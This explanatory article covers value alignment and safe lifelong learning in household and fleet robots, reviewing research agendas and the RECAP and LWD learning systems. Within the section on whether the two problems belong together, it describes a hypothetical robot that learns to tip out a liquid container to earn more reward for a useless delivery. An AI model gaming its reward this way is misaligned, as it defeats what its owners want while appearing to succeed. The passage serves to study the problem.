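# Value alignment and safe lifelong learning as open problems in robotics

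## What does it mean for a robot to keep learning?

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which machines acquire skills from data and experience instead of following hand-written rules. Most of these robots learn only before delivery. Robots that keep learning at work raise two further problems, which roboticists consider unsolved. Value alignment means that a robot's goals match what the people it serves or affects want or believe is right. Safe lifelong learning means that a robot gains knowledge and skills throughout its working life without harming anyone, either while practicing or later because of what it learned.

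Both problems are easiest to see in a home. A family might buy a wheeled robot with one arm, a two-fingered gripper and a pair of cameras to set the table, make lunch and do the laundry. Mendez Mendez (2023) uses a similar robot to argue for lifelong learning in *Embodied lifelong learning for decision making*. Over the years, the family will replace the dishwasher, move the sofa, take in a grandmother and change its mind about where the good glasses go. The robot's joints will wear, and some of the skills it arrived with will no longer suit the home.

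### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

Learning mainly changes a robot's policy, the rule it uses to turn what it senses into actions. A policy can be written as a function, a = π(s), where s is the sensed state (camera images, joint angles, the force on the gripper) and a is the action. In current robots, this function is usually a neural network. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts.

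One way to train a robot is from demonstrations. A person guides the arm through a chore many times, by hand or by remote control, and a training program adjusts the network's weights until its output for each recorded moment is close to what the person did. Nobody has to define success in numbers. However, a small error can move the arm into a position that no demonstration included, where its next action is likely to be worse.

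Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Engineers write a reward function, a score that stands in for what people want, and training makes the robot more likely to choose actions that lead to a high total. *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control* (Thrun, 1994) describes an early example in which Xavier, a mobile robot at Carnegie Mellon University, had to drive to a marked object in a laboratory. Every three seconds it selected one of seven actions, from sharp turns to straight motion. It earned 100 points for stopping at the marker, lost 100 for losing sight of it, and received no points otherwise. Each step of delay multiplied the value of a future reward by 0.9, so success ten actions away was worth about 35 points. The score did not cover collisions, which Thrun handled with a hand-written routine that slowed or turned the robot whenever an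 obstacle blocked its path, regardless of the action the policy had selected.

A household robot today would more likely run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers typically start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. A single policy can then handle both "put the cups away" and "fold the towels", which used to require separate controllers.

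### Lifelong, continual and open-ended learning

The idea of a robot that learns throughout its life goes back at least to *Lifelong Robot Learning* (Thrun and Mitchell, 1995), which observed that the field had concentrated on single tasks, each studied in isolation. A robot that meets many tasks over its lifetime can learn the regularities of its body and surroundings and carry them from one task to the next. Thrun and Mitchell argued that this saves time, because trials on real robots are slow and transferred knowledge reduces the number needed. They tested two approaches on a HERO-2000 mobile robot, which learned to navigate unknown indoor spaces and to find and fetch an object.

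In Thrun's experiments with the robot Xavier, the transferable knowledge was in a set of networks that predicted how each action would change the sensor readings. Xavier learned to reach a fixed target in fewer than 19 attempts with those networks and in up to 24 without them. For targets that moved between attempts, the figures were 25 and 35. The saving is real but modest, and it comes from seven experiments. The counts also leave out the data used to train the prediction networks, which grew to about 3,000 examples, most of which Thrun collected as a by-product of other runs. He froze those networks while the robot learned to steer, and each task took under ten minutes of operation, so lifelong learning was still an ambition.

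Researchers have since used three terms with overlapping meanings. Liu writes in *Learning on the Job* (2020) that lifelong and continual learning "basically mean the same thing" but differ in emphasis. In this account, research on lifelong learning focuses on using the first N tasks to help with task N+1, while research on continual learning, the term deep-learning researchers prefer, focuses on preventing task N+1 from damaging what was learned on the first N. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) nearly reverses this distinction, treating resistance to forgetting as the defining feature of lifelong learning. A workable convention is to use "lifelong learning" for a robot's acquisition of knowledge and skills throughout its working life, and "continual learning" for the algorithms that learn from a sequence of tasks or data.

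Open-ended learning drops an assumption that the other two usually keep, that somebody gives the robot its tasks. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) defines it as continuous learning without a specific assigned task. Designers instead give the robot internal rewards for observations unlike any in its memory, for events that its own model failed to predict, or for getting better at something. *DREAM Architecture* (2020) contrasts open-ended learning with Thrun and Mitchell's definition, which assumes that the possible sensor states and actions are the same across tasks and known in advance. An open-ended learner has to cope when its designer knows neither the task nor the setting.

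In a home, a lifelong learner gets better at folding towels because the family keeps asking it to. With no tasks to do, an open-ended learner may spend an afternoon opening drawers because their contents are new to it. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that such a robot might search a personal bag, break fragile things while handling them, or enter a forbidden room.

### Why learning cannot stop, and what it can cost

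Mendez Mendez objects to the obvious alternative, training one very large policy in the factory and leaving it alone, because it assumes that the world won't change. People's wishes change, furniture moves, owners take their robots to new homes, and motors degrade. Even if nothing changed, he adds, a factory-trained model would make mistakes that feedback in the home could correct.

The first difficulty is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a robot was trained on and those it meets. Suppose that after two years the gears in the elbow have worn, and a command that used to raise the forearm by 30 degrees now raises it by 27. The policy hasn't changed, so when it sees the same plate and the same shelf it outputs the same command, and the plate now hits the edge of the shelf.

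More training can repair this, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability when a network is trained on something new. Suppose the robot already lifts wine glasses with a light grip, and the family now wants it to handle wet saucepans, which need a hard one. Both skills depend on the same weights. Training on saucepans adjusts those weights to reduce the error on saucepans. If the new data contains no wine glasses, the training process doesn't measure the rising error on glasses, and the robot breaks the next one it lifts. Liu describes the same mechanism in general terms, saying that each new task is likely to change the weights that earlier tasks depend on. Experiments have to determine how far this erodes safe behaviour in practice.

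Mendez Mendez thinks a single large network is the wrong starting point for a robot that must keep changing. He would divide the robot's abilities into modules, so that learning to soak a sponge doesn't affect plate detection and engineers can write safety-critical parts, such as obstacle avoidance, by hand. He concedes that one network trained end to end often performs better when data are plentiful. VLAs rely on this advantage, but without separate modules, learning a new skill can disrupt old ones and safety-critical parts are harder to write by hand.

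### Three ways a robot changes after delivery

The family's robot can change in three ways, which differ in who teaches it and who could inspect the result before the robot acts on it.

A robot can adapt on board, using its own experience in its own house. Some of this adaptation is quick correction, such as estimating how far a worn elbow falls short and adding the difference to each command. Some is slower retraining of a skill. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of large robot models, treats these as separate stages, with real-time adjustment in one and continuous learning in "slower outer loops" in the other. On-board adaptation suits whatever is peculiar to one machine or kitchen, but nobody outside the house sees the new behaviour before the robot acts on it. It is also less common, since most existing approaches deploy a fixed model, according to *Towards General Purpose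 Robots at Scale* (Yue, 2025).

Robots can also keep learning through their manufacturer. In fleet learning, engineers train one shared policy on the experience of many robots and send the update back to all of them. Yue describes the hope behind this as a data flywheel, in which more robots in homes yield more varied data, better data yield better robots, and better robots find more buyers. A manufacturer can test an update before release, but any fault the tests miss reaches every robot at about the same time, and a family's robot may suddenly behave differently although nothing has changed in their home. Mendez Mendez raises two further difficulties. If one robot learns to make coffee, the others should learn to make it the way their own users like it. Each release also reveals a little about the homes that supplied the data. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical guarantee against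 such leaks, weakens with each release, and lifelong learning sets no limit on the number of releases.

The user can also teach the robot directly, by showing it a chore, correcting it partway through one, or answering its questions. Liu imagines a robot greeter in a hotel that asks an unfamiliar guest's name, takes a few pictures and recognises the guest next time. Direct teaching is the natural way for a robot to learn a household's habits, but the quality of what it learns depends on the teacher. A six-year-old, for example, could teach it an unsafe way to carry a knife.

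### Two meanings of alignment

Roboticists mostly use "value alignment" in a narrow sense. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) defines the problem as ensuring that the objectives of intelligent systems match those of their human users. In its test case, a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot initially estimates that salad is more likely. The pair score only if they cook the dish the person wants.

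Other papers define the match more precisely. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of trust in autonomous systems, uses utility, a number for how good an action is in a given situation. The robot's utility should equal the user's, within some tolerance. *Goal Alignment* (2023) uses goals instead. A stated goal is misaligned if the robot has at least one sequence of actions that would achieve it without achieving what the person meant. "Nothing left on the table" is misaligned because the robot could sweep the plates onto the floor.

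Patel and Chernova (2026) give the most developed version for homes in *Robots That Take Initiative*, which is about robots that help without being asked. They compare life with the robot to life without it and score the difference as ΔV − ΔC, where V is the value of the goals the user achieves and C is the cost, mainly the user's effort. A robot that puts things in the wrong place gets a negative score, because someone must undo its work. Other people enter this formula only through their influence on what the user wants.

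*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible answers to the question of what a robot should align with. Suppose an owner asks for a beer every evening. A robot that follows his instructions brings a beer. One that follows his intentions brings a cold beer from his own fridge. One that follows his revealed preferences, meaning those his behaviour shows, keeps the fridge stocked without being asked. One that follows his informed preferences does what he would want after reading his liver test results, and one that serves his interests does what is in fact good for him. One aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

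Gabriel gives three reasons why preferences can differ from the other possible targets of alignment. People prefer things that harm them. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt their preferences to deprivation, like a grandmother who no longer asks for help on the stairs because nobody ever came. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and deny that preferences are basic. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values resist the trade-offs on a single scale that a reward function requires. They would align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

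The roboticists reply that, in practice, a robot can learn people's preferences from their behaviour, an advantage Gabriel grants, whereas no one has yet written down the standard of a good domestic assistant in a form that a robot could train on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Laying a table is such a task, but the narrow definition starts to fail when the robot has to run a household with several people in it.

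### A robot can be aligned and dangerous

Safety is also distinct from doing what the owner wants. A robot told to clear the hall before guests arrive may clear it as its owner wants and knock over a neighbour who came early. It may also iron a pile of shirts meant for charity, which is the wrong task but hurts nobody. Gabriel makes the second point about AI in general, arguing that a system can be safe and reliable and still fall far short of what people want.

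In the broad sense that philosophers give the word, an accident like this is often a failure of alignment, because the owner never wanted the neighbour hurt. But *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that much of the research has tended to align systems with a single human operator, which leaves out visitors such as the neighbour. A robot with a faultless objective can also injure people because its elbow joint is worn or low sun has blinded its camera.

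The distinction also has an engineering reason. What a robot has learned about people's wishes may be wrong, and in a lifelong learner it keeps changing, so a limit on harm is most useful if it holds even when the learned objective is mistaken. Engineers therefore keep the safety constraint, a limit on harm or risk, separate from the reward. Xavier's obstacle routine served as such a constraint in 1994. Baldassarre and colleagues similarly distinguish a user's purpose, such as sorting fruit, from a designer's purpose of not hurting people or damaging things, which applies whatever the robot's use.

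Learning can improve a robot's alignment at the expense of its safety. If the family is pleased whenever the chores finish early, a robot that learns from their approval may start driving faster through the hall. This matches their wishes better, but if the robot doubles its speed with the same brakes, it needs four times the distance to stop for the grandmother.

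## Why are alignment and safe lifelong learning on robotics' list of open problems?

Groups of roboticists publish research agendas that tell funders and other roboticists what robots still can't do, but the field has no official list of open problems. At least one prominent agenda clearly includes safe lifelong learning. Agendas mostly cover value alignment in parts and under other names, and roboticists have seldom treated it and safe lifelong learning as a single problem.

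Eleven roboticists from Europe, the United States, Japan and Australia, including Billard and Albu-Schaeffer, make the strongest case for lifelong learning in *Which AI for robotics?* (2025). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in June 2025 as *A Roadmap for AI in Robotics*. The paper reviews what AI has done for robots since the 1990s and what prevents their wider use. They consider the primary long-term challenge to be designing robots that learn throughout their lives, while guaranteeing that people can deploy and use them safely and keeping their computing demands sustainable.

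### What a changing robot has to guarantee

Like Mendez Mendez, Billard and colleagues think that factory training can't prepare a robot for everything it will encounter. Having the robot learn on the job raises four questions that they leave open.

They first ask how anyone could be assured of such a robot's performance. Assurance for an ordinary machine comes from testing the product the customer will receive, but a robot that learns keeps changing slightly from month to month.

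They next ask how to test a robot when nobody knows in advance which situations it will meet or what it will learn from them. What it will learn is harder to test, because testers can fill a mock kitchen with saucepans and wine glasses, but they can't predict what a robot will conclude from a toddler who claps whenever the robot drops a spoon.

The other two questions are how a robot with limited storage should choose what to discard to make room for new learning, and how it can avoid accidentally losing important abilities. Frequency of use is a poor guide to importance. A household robot may fold towels every day and never have to stop for someone who falls in front of it, yet being able to stop matters far more. Somebody has to rank the robot's abilities by how much they matter to people, so deciding what to keep involves a judgment about values.

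Billard and colleagues imagine learning modules that run continuously alongside a separate control module, which carries out policies that engineers have validated. This separation is meant to prevent the robot from acting on behaviour it has only partly learned, but it doesn't settle when a new skill may move from the learning modules to the control module. They also expect regulators to struggle to verify that a robot still meets its safety standards as its capabilities change.

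The robot's body changes too. Billard and colleagues point out that after five or eight years of operation, it may need a different gripper or motor. If a technician replaces a worn gripper with a stronger one, the command that used to squeeze a glass with 5 newtons might now squeeze it with 8. Every grip the robot has learned would then be wrong by some amount, and the right correction may differ between a glass and a saucepan. Billard and colleagues write that the field lacks good algorithms for carrying knowledge across even small changes of body without retraining or human help. This lack undercuts Thrun and Mitchell's hope that a robot could save time by reusing what it learned about its own body.

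The robot has to practise to relearn, and it can't do all of that practice in simulation. Simulators still model contact forces and soft materials poorly, and both are common in a kitchen. Billard and colleagues conclude that robots will probably have to explore in the real world throughout their lives, without damaging themselves or their surroundings.

Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, explain why safe learning is difficult for a robot that learns by trial and error without a model of what its actions will cause. Such a robot can't avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. A person could step in before the damage happens, as a parent does with an infant, but Gu and colleagues consider the human labour prohibitive for complex tasks. They would reduce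 it by letting the robot ask questions and explain itself, so that a person doesn't have to watch every movement.

### Value alignment under other names

The preprint by Billard and colleagues never uses the phrase "value alignment". Some of their demands overlap with the concept, but none covers it fully.

They argue that a robot working near a person needs a theory of mind, meaning a model of what the person may do next and how the person might interpret the robot's task. They add that this model can quickly become more complicated than the robot's model of itself. A robot can hardly serve people's wishes without such a model, but predicting what people will do doesn't ensure that its goals match theirs. For example, a robot that perfectly predicts that the grandmother will step aside could use the prediction to drive straight at her.

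They also want people to be able to explain what a robot did and to hold somebody accountable for it. An explanation helps an owner discover that the robot is pursuing the wrong thing, before or after it causes trouble. Holding somebody accountable for accidents gives manufacturers a reason to care about alignment but doesn't show them how to achieve it. They come closest to the narrow definition when they briefly note that reinforcement learning is limited because its success depends on knowing beforehand how to define a good reward.

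Gu and colleagues divide the work of making a learning robot safe around people into three stages: safe exploration, safety value alignment and safe collaboration. The robot first learns about its surroundings through actions that harm nobody. It then learns to behave safely while following the intentions of the people around it. Finally, it works with them towards shared goals, for example by handing over objects or helping to assemble a product.

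The middle stage is needed because a machine can detect only some kinds of harm for itself. Engineers can turn the signal from a collision or a broken arm directly into a penalty. Other cases require a moral judgement that no sensor measures, such as Gu and colleagues' example of whether a self-driving car should cut into a queue to reach its destination sooner. The robot has to learn such judgements from people, and current methods generally assume that those people understand the dangers and report them correctly.

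Gu and colleagues doubt this assumption, because people may label a dangerous action as safe by mistake, hold different values from one another, or mislead the robot on purpose. They list robustness to such feedback as one of four open challenges. The other three are making the robot's state visible to its teacher, coping with unstable, uncertain or unknown surroundings, and learning from less data, since human feedback is expensive.

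The sequence of stages suits a robot that explores a new place and then settles down to work, but it suits a lifelong learner less well. Gu and colleagues don't discuss lifelong learning, but if robots must keep exploring all their lives, as Billard and colleagues expect, the first stage, exploration, never ends. The order is also less strict than it looks, because a robot needs some idea of what people count as harm before it can explore safely. Gu and colleagues suggest bringing value alignment into the exploration stage to make robots more adaptable.

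### What the roadmaps leave out

The broader agendas cover both problems less. *The grand challenges of Science Robotics* (2018) lists ten challenges drawn from a global survey led by Guang-Zhong Yang of Imperial College London. According to its abstract, seven concern underlying technologies, two concern social and medical robots, and the last concerns responsible innovation, including ethics and security. The abstract mentions neither value alignment nor lifelong learning. Axios' *The 10 challenges facing the robot future* (2018) described the vacuum cleaner as the high point of useful commercial robotics, so a household machine that learned for years may have seemed remote.

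The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024) covers most parts of the problem, but in separate places. It grew out of about 120 short papers and three workshops with people from universities and industry. The section on running AI aboard the robot, which also covers energy use and processing delays, calls for continual learning so that robots can pick up skills and adapt over time, but the entry doesn't mention safety. Elsewhere, the roadmap describes a growing need to certify the safety of controllers that learn from data, and calls for safety standards that take account of machine learning. A passage on robots that share a workspace with people describes reinforcement learning as already very good at adapting to a user's preferences.

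The roadmap's chapters on research and on society don't use the phrase "value alignment", although the society chapter ends with the hope that robotics will fit "the broader societal values". Neither chapter connects learning from preferences with the risk of a robot learning something unsafe.

That roadmap appears every four years, most recently in 2024. IEEE RAS's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month* reported in July 2026 that the federal government has no robotics strategy of its own. The industry and think-tank proposals it describes are mostly about getting more robots into American factories, through measures such as tax incentives, worker training and restrictions on Chinese technology.

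Henrik Christensen, who organised the American roadmap, has also written a global one covering 2025 to 2035. The headline findings in Robohub's summary, *Global robotics technology roadmap* (2026), deal with market size, VLAs, soft materials, humanoids and regulation. Neither value alignment nor safe lifelong learning is among them, though the roadmap's table of contents includes safety and deployment.

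*A road map for responsible robotics* (2025) reports on a seminar held in September 2023 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. In the abstract, the participants call for robots that promote "human agency and humane values", a goal that goes well beyond satisfying an owner and is closer to alignment in its broad sense.

These omissions are weak evidence about how much the problems matter. People write national roadmaps partly to win funding and organize them by component (grippers, sensors, planning, control), so they easily leave out problems that arise between components. Still, a reader who relied on the roadmaps for the field's priorities would conclude that continual learning is a matter of computing power and that the problem of preferences is largely solved.

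### Do the two problems belong together?

Levine and Dragan's *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety* connects the two problems most directly. This 2017 proposal describes experiments on robots that learn continuously, focusing on misspecified objectives, which are reward functions that leave out part of what people want. Levine and Dragan ask how far current learning methods can abuse or misread simple instructions, and what other problems appear when robots improve themselves in real surroundings. They also ask how well existing remedies work, and whether the failures are obvious or need special cues to detect.

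One planned test has a mobile robot deliver a container of liquid. The job is easier if the robot empties the container first, but then the delivery is useless. An example with invented numbers shows how a robot could learn to do this. The robot earns 100 points for delivering the container and loses one point for every second it takes. Driving carefully with a full container takes 60 seconds and earns 40 points. Tipping out the liquid takes 5 seconds and rushing over with the empty container takes 20, which earns 75 points.

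A robot that has only learned to drive carefully will keep delivering water. If it continues to experiment, it may one day tip the container, receive a higher score than it would for delivering the water, and become more likely to tip it again. Neither the reward nor the owner's wishes have changed, but through further learning the robot has found a behavior that scores well and that the owner doesn't want. A robot that learns for ten years has far more opportunities to find such behaviors than one that stops after a month.

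Drift can also come from the data. In an earlier large-scale grasping experiment by Levine and others, the robot found a successful way to pick up rubber erasers early on, and so came to prefer them overwhelmingly. A robot that chooses its own attempts can strengthen such a preference, because each success leads it to practise more on the same object and less on others. The eraser case is a single observation and did no harm, but unlike the container example, it actually happened. It shows that a robot can develop an unintended preference while practising an ordinary task.

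An engineer could fix the container problem by rewarding only full deliveries. Such fixes work for failures somebody has foreseen, but Levine and Dragan offer what they call a plausible argument that hand-written rewards will miss many others, because the number of ways to misread a simple reward may grow exponentially with the complexity of the surroundings. Suppose a room holds ten objects, including the container, and each can end up either fine or ruined. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible outcomes. If the reward depends only on the container, 512 of those outcomes earn it, but only one leaves every object fine. With twenty objects, 524,288 outcomes earn it.

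The number of those outcomes overstates the danger, since most of them earn the robot no extra reward and it therefore has no incentive to cause them. The danger depends on how many are shortcuts to extra reward. That can't be worked out by theory alone, so Levine and Dragan wanted experiments in realistic settings.

If people can't write down all their wishes before a robot starts work, the robot has to learn some of them later, so alignment also depends on learning. Often people haven't formed those wishes yet. For example, a family may have no view about vacuuming during the baby's nap until the robot does it.

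People's feedback also changes as the robot improves. Gu and colleagues cite experiments by James MacGlashan and others indicating that feedback depends on what the robot currently does. In the first week, the family may praise the robot for getting a plate to the table at all. By the tenth week, they may say nothing when it does the same, or complain that the plate is crooked. A robot that treats feedback as a fixed measure of what people want could take the silence to mean that the family no longer wants the table set.

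Together, these points are a good reason to study the two problems on the same robot. They don't show that continued learning usually makes alignment worse; experiments would have to test that. A robot could also learn what its household wants without changing how it moves.

### The case for freezing a robot's policy

A simpler way to build robots is to train the policy, freeze it, have it certified and sell it. This may well be the right choice for most robots. A machine that moves boxes between the same two conveyor belts gains little from learning after delivery, and every change could break something. It works in what Gu and colleagues call a trusted environment, one that is stable and fully known, where they think engineers can ensure safety.

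Billard and colleagues argue for lifelong learning, but they also provide some of the best support for freezing a robot's weights. They write that no regulator would approve robots for safety-critical work unless the robots behave predictably and meet performance guarantees. Freezing the weights makes behaviour easier to predict, because customers get the same network that testers examined. Freezing isn't enough by itself, because Billard and colleagues add that engineers can't currently explain and correct the failures of deep learning that works without an explicit model, and this applies to a frozen network as much as to a changing one. They prefer to combine learning with control methods that come with mathematical guarantees.

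A stronger argument is that safety testing takes a long time and lifelong learning makes the results out of date. Suppose a manufacturer wants to be 95 per cent confident that its robot injures someone in fewer than one task in 10,000. A standard rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the target rate, which gives about 30,000 representative test tasks, all completed without injury. At a minute each, they take 500 hours. One such test covers every robot that runs the same frozen policy under similar conditions. But if a thousand robots each retrain themselves overnight, the result no longer applies to any of them the next morning.

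The Computing Community Consortium's roadmap notes that companies developing self-driving cars test their systems over millions of miles. It calls for less burdensome methods, such as evaluating a robot on data recorded during earlier runs.

However, freezing the policy doesn't stop the robot's body and home from changing, so the test result gradually becomes less useful. Freezing also preserves mistakes along with skills. A frozen robot that tips out the water will do so every day, although a repeated fault is at least easy to notice and report.

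A robot can adapt to much of what a household wants without any change to its model's weights. If the family moves the good glasses to the top shelf, the robot can store that as a note, and a frozen vision-language-action (VLA) model can read the note as part of its instructions. This works for facts and simple preferences, but it won't teach the robot to hold a wet saucepan or use a new gripper. Even a note can affect safety, since "have dinner ready by six" gives the robot a reason to hurry.

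For skills that do need retraining, a manufacturer can periodically unfreeze the policy, train it, test it and freeze it again. Billard and colleagues' separation of learning modules from validated control would allow something similar inside a single robot. On this view, the two camps disagree mainly about how often a robot should change and who checks it first. Both answers depend on how long testing takes. If a test takes 500 hours, a manufacturer that runs one robot around the clock needs about three weeks to check an update, but a family that buys a new saucepan may want the robot to use it the next day.

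## How do deployed robots learn today?

Two research systems from 2025 and 2026 differ in how often they update a robot's policy. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops VLAs, collects a batch of attempts from its robots and retrains the policy before redeploying it. AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, and its academic partners update a fleet's shared policy while the robots are working. Both systems have made robots measurably better at long, fiddly tasks. But both base the reward on success and speed, so harm affects it mainly when it leads a person to mark an attempt as failed. There is far less evidence that the robots households and warehouses can order in 2026 learn from use.

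### Learning in batches

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method. The researchers start with a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, and add demonstrations of the task they want it to master. They then go through three steps, which they can repeat.

The robot first attempts the task a few hundred times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert operator watches and takes over by remote control to prevent a serious mistake or to show the robot how to recover from one. Amin and colleagues don't expect these corrections to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts can't improve subtle things such as overall speed.

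Next, they train a value function, a second and smaller network that takes in the camera images and the instruction and predicts how far the robot is from finishing. The prediction depends on the reward. Every time step costs 1 point, except the last, which costs nothing if the attempt succeeded and a large fixed penalty if it failed. From any moment in a successful attempt, the points still to come therefore equal minus the number of steps left. A value of −3,000 means that the robot probably needs about 3,000 more steps. (Amin and colleagues rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0, which doesn't affect the idea.)

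In the last step they use the value function to judge individual actions. The advantage of an action is the difference between how things went after it and how the value function expected them to go:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now), with N = 50.

Suppose a robot making espresso has an estimated 3,000 steps to go, and 50 steps later the estimate is 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50, because the robot took 50 steps and got 100 steps closer. If it fumbles the coffee holder instead and the estimate rises to 3,400, the advantage is −50 − 3,400 + 3,000 = −450.

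The training program then adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input and trains the policy to reproduce every recorded action under its matching label, so bad attempts are useful too. During deployment, the robot always gets the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went with that label in training. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold between the labels so that about 40 per cent of the new data counts as positive, rather than setting it at zero. For T-shirts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they cut the share to about 10 per cent. Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that experts correct well.

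Each new round of training starts from the original pretrained weights, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. Only the collected data carries over between rounds. This is close to the cycle of unfreezing, training and refreezing that a cautious manufacturer might choose, although the paper includes no safety test before the robot goes back to work.

### What the practice achieved

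The test robot had two arms, each with a two-fingered gripper, and three cameras. It folded laundry, made double espressos on a commercial machine and assembled cardboard boxes. Each task had a time limit, from 200 seconds for an espresso or a T-shirt to 600 for a box.

Amin and colleagues compared each final policy with the version that had learned the task only from demonstrations. On espresso and on button-up shirts, the hardest laundry item they measured, successful completions per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved. Training the espresso policy took 414 attempts without corrections and another 429 with them. The final policies succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every task except the varied laundry.

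Progress wasn't always steady. With T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised hourly output by about half. In box assembly, output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. A manufacturer that had released the first update would have given its customers a slower robot, so each release needs testing even when the robot has learned from more experience.

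The paper also tested whether RECAP could remove one particular bad habit, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for training dangerous habits out of robots, although the test used a single orange shirt in a fixed starting position. The paper's main text attributes the improvement to trial and error without any corrections, but its appendix lists several hundred correction episodes for the same experiment.

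The robots also made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. (Physical Intelligence rounds the 13 hours up to "an entire day" in its announcement.) These runs show that the policies can work for long periods, while the before-and-after evidence comes from the timed trials.

### Learning during the shift

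Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning while Deploying* that robots adapt slowly when data collection, training and redeployment happen in turn. Their system, LWD, updates the policy while the robots are using it. They ran it on 16 two-armed AGIBOT robots that share one VLA, adapted from an earlier Physical Intelligence model. Four robots did four grocery restocking tasks: filling flat shelves, returning misplaced items, loading a freezer with a door and loading an open cooler. The other twelve worked in threes on tasks that take three to five minutes: brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes in a box.

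Before the shift began, Wang and colleagues pretrained the system on 652.5 hours of recordings, about half of them demonstrations. Another 128 hours were attempts by earlier policies, both successful and failed. In the remaining 188 hours, human operators deliberately explored ways the tasks can go wrong. This spared the robots some of the trial and error that worried Gu and colleagues, at least for failures the operators thought of.

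Then the fleet worked for four hours, which gave about 60 robot-hours of new experience. The loop runs as follows:

1. Each robot carries out its task with the current policy. An operator takes over if the attempt seems to need correcting.
2. When the attempt ends, the robot uploads the whole recording, with a label for success or failure, to a shared store called a replay buffer.
3. A central computer, the learner, draws about half of each training batch from the new recordings and half from the old ones, and adjusts the policy.
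4. After every 50 training steps, the learner publishes the new policy. Each robot loads it before its next attempt.

Wang and colleagues timed an eight-hour run in which a recording typically reached the learner 41 seconds after the attempt ended, and a new policy typically reached a robot 38 seconds after publication. A 500-hour safety test would take far too long to run within that loop.

LWD has to work out which of several thousand movements led to success. It trains a critic, a network that scores each second of movement by the success likely to follow. It also uses these scores to estimate how good each situation is. LWD keeps the whole spread of scores and takes a figure near the top, whereas the usual practice is to use a single average. Suppose the recordings contain ten grips on a teapot, of which three reliably work and seven fail. An average would rate the situation as poor,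 but LWD's rating reflects the grips that work. When the spread suggests that the estimate is uncertain, LWD uses a lower figure. Training then adjusts the policy's movements slightly to raise the critic's score. During the shift, it changes only the part of the policy that generates motion, not the part that handles images and language.

Wang and colleagues compared LWD with a policy trained only on demonstrations and with two other ways of learning from experience. One was their own version of RECAP, adapted to train a single policy for all eight tasks. The other was HG-DAgger, an older method in which the robot imitates human corrections.

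| Method | Data beyond the demonstrations | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | None | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | About 60 robot-hours, with corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | Two rounds of about 60 robot-hours | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LWD before the shift | 316 hours of earlier attempts and staged failures | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
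| LWD after the shift | The same, plus about 60 robot-hours | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The best evidence for learning on the job is the difference between the last two rows, which show the same system before and after its shift. Nearly all of the gain came on the long tasks. The comparison with RECAP is weaker evidence, because a rival team implemented RECAP and LWD also had the staged failures to learn from. Experience alone didn't account for the whole gain. When Wang and colleagues replaced the spread of scores with a single number, the shift raised the long-task score only from 0.72 to 0.78.

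The headline average success rate of 95 per cent combines two kinds of score. A grocery attempt either succeeds or fails. On the long tasks, evaluators scored each step, giving half a point if it needed a retry or came out slightly wrong, and averaged the steps. An average of 0.91 could mean that the robot finished every drink but needed a retry or made a slight error in 18 per cent of the steps, or that it failed 9 per cent of the steps outright. In the second case, if a task has six steps and failures are independent, only about 57 per cent of attempts would have no failed step (0.91⁶ ≈ 0.57).

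### What the rewards leave out

LWD's reward is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, with no separate term for a spill, a collision or a near miss. A spill therefore lowers the reward only if the person labelling the attempt decides that it ruined the task.

RECAP's labels are somewhat richer. Raters judge each attempt on several measures of quality, which Amin and colleagues combine into one verdict. In the espresso task, spilling the coffee or dropping the coffee holder counts as failure, so the robot in the earlier example that emptied its container to deliver it faster would gain nothing here if the rater noticed. But all failures carry the same penalty, so a robot that scalds someone with the coffee is penalized no more than one that runs out of time, which is the most common failure in box assembly.

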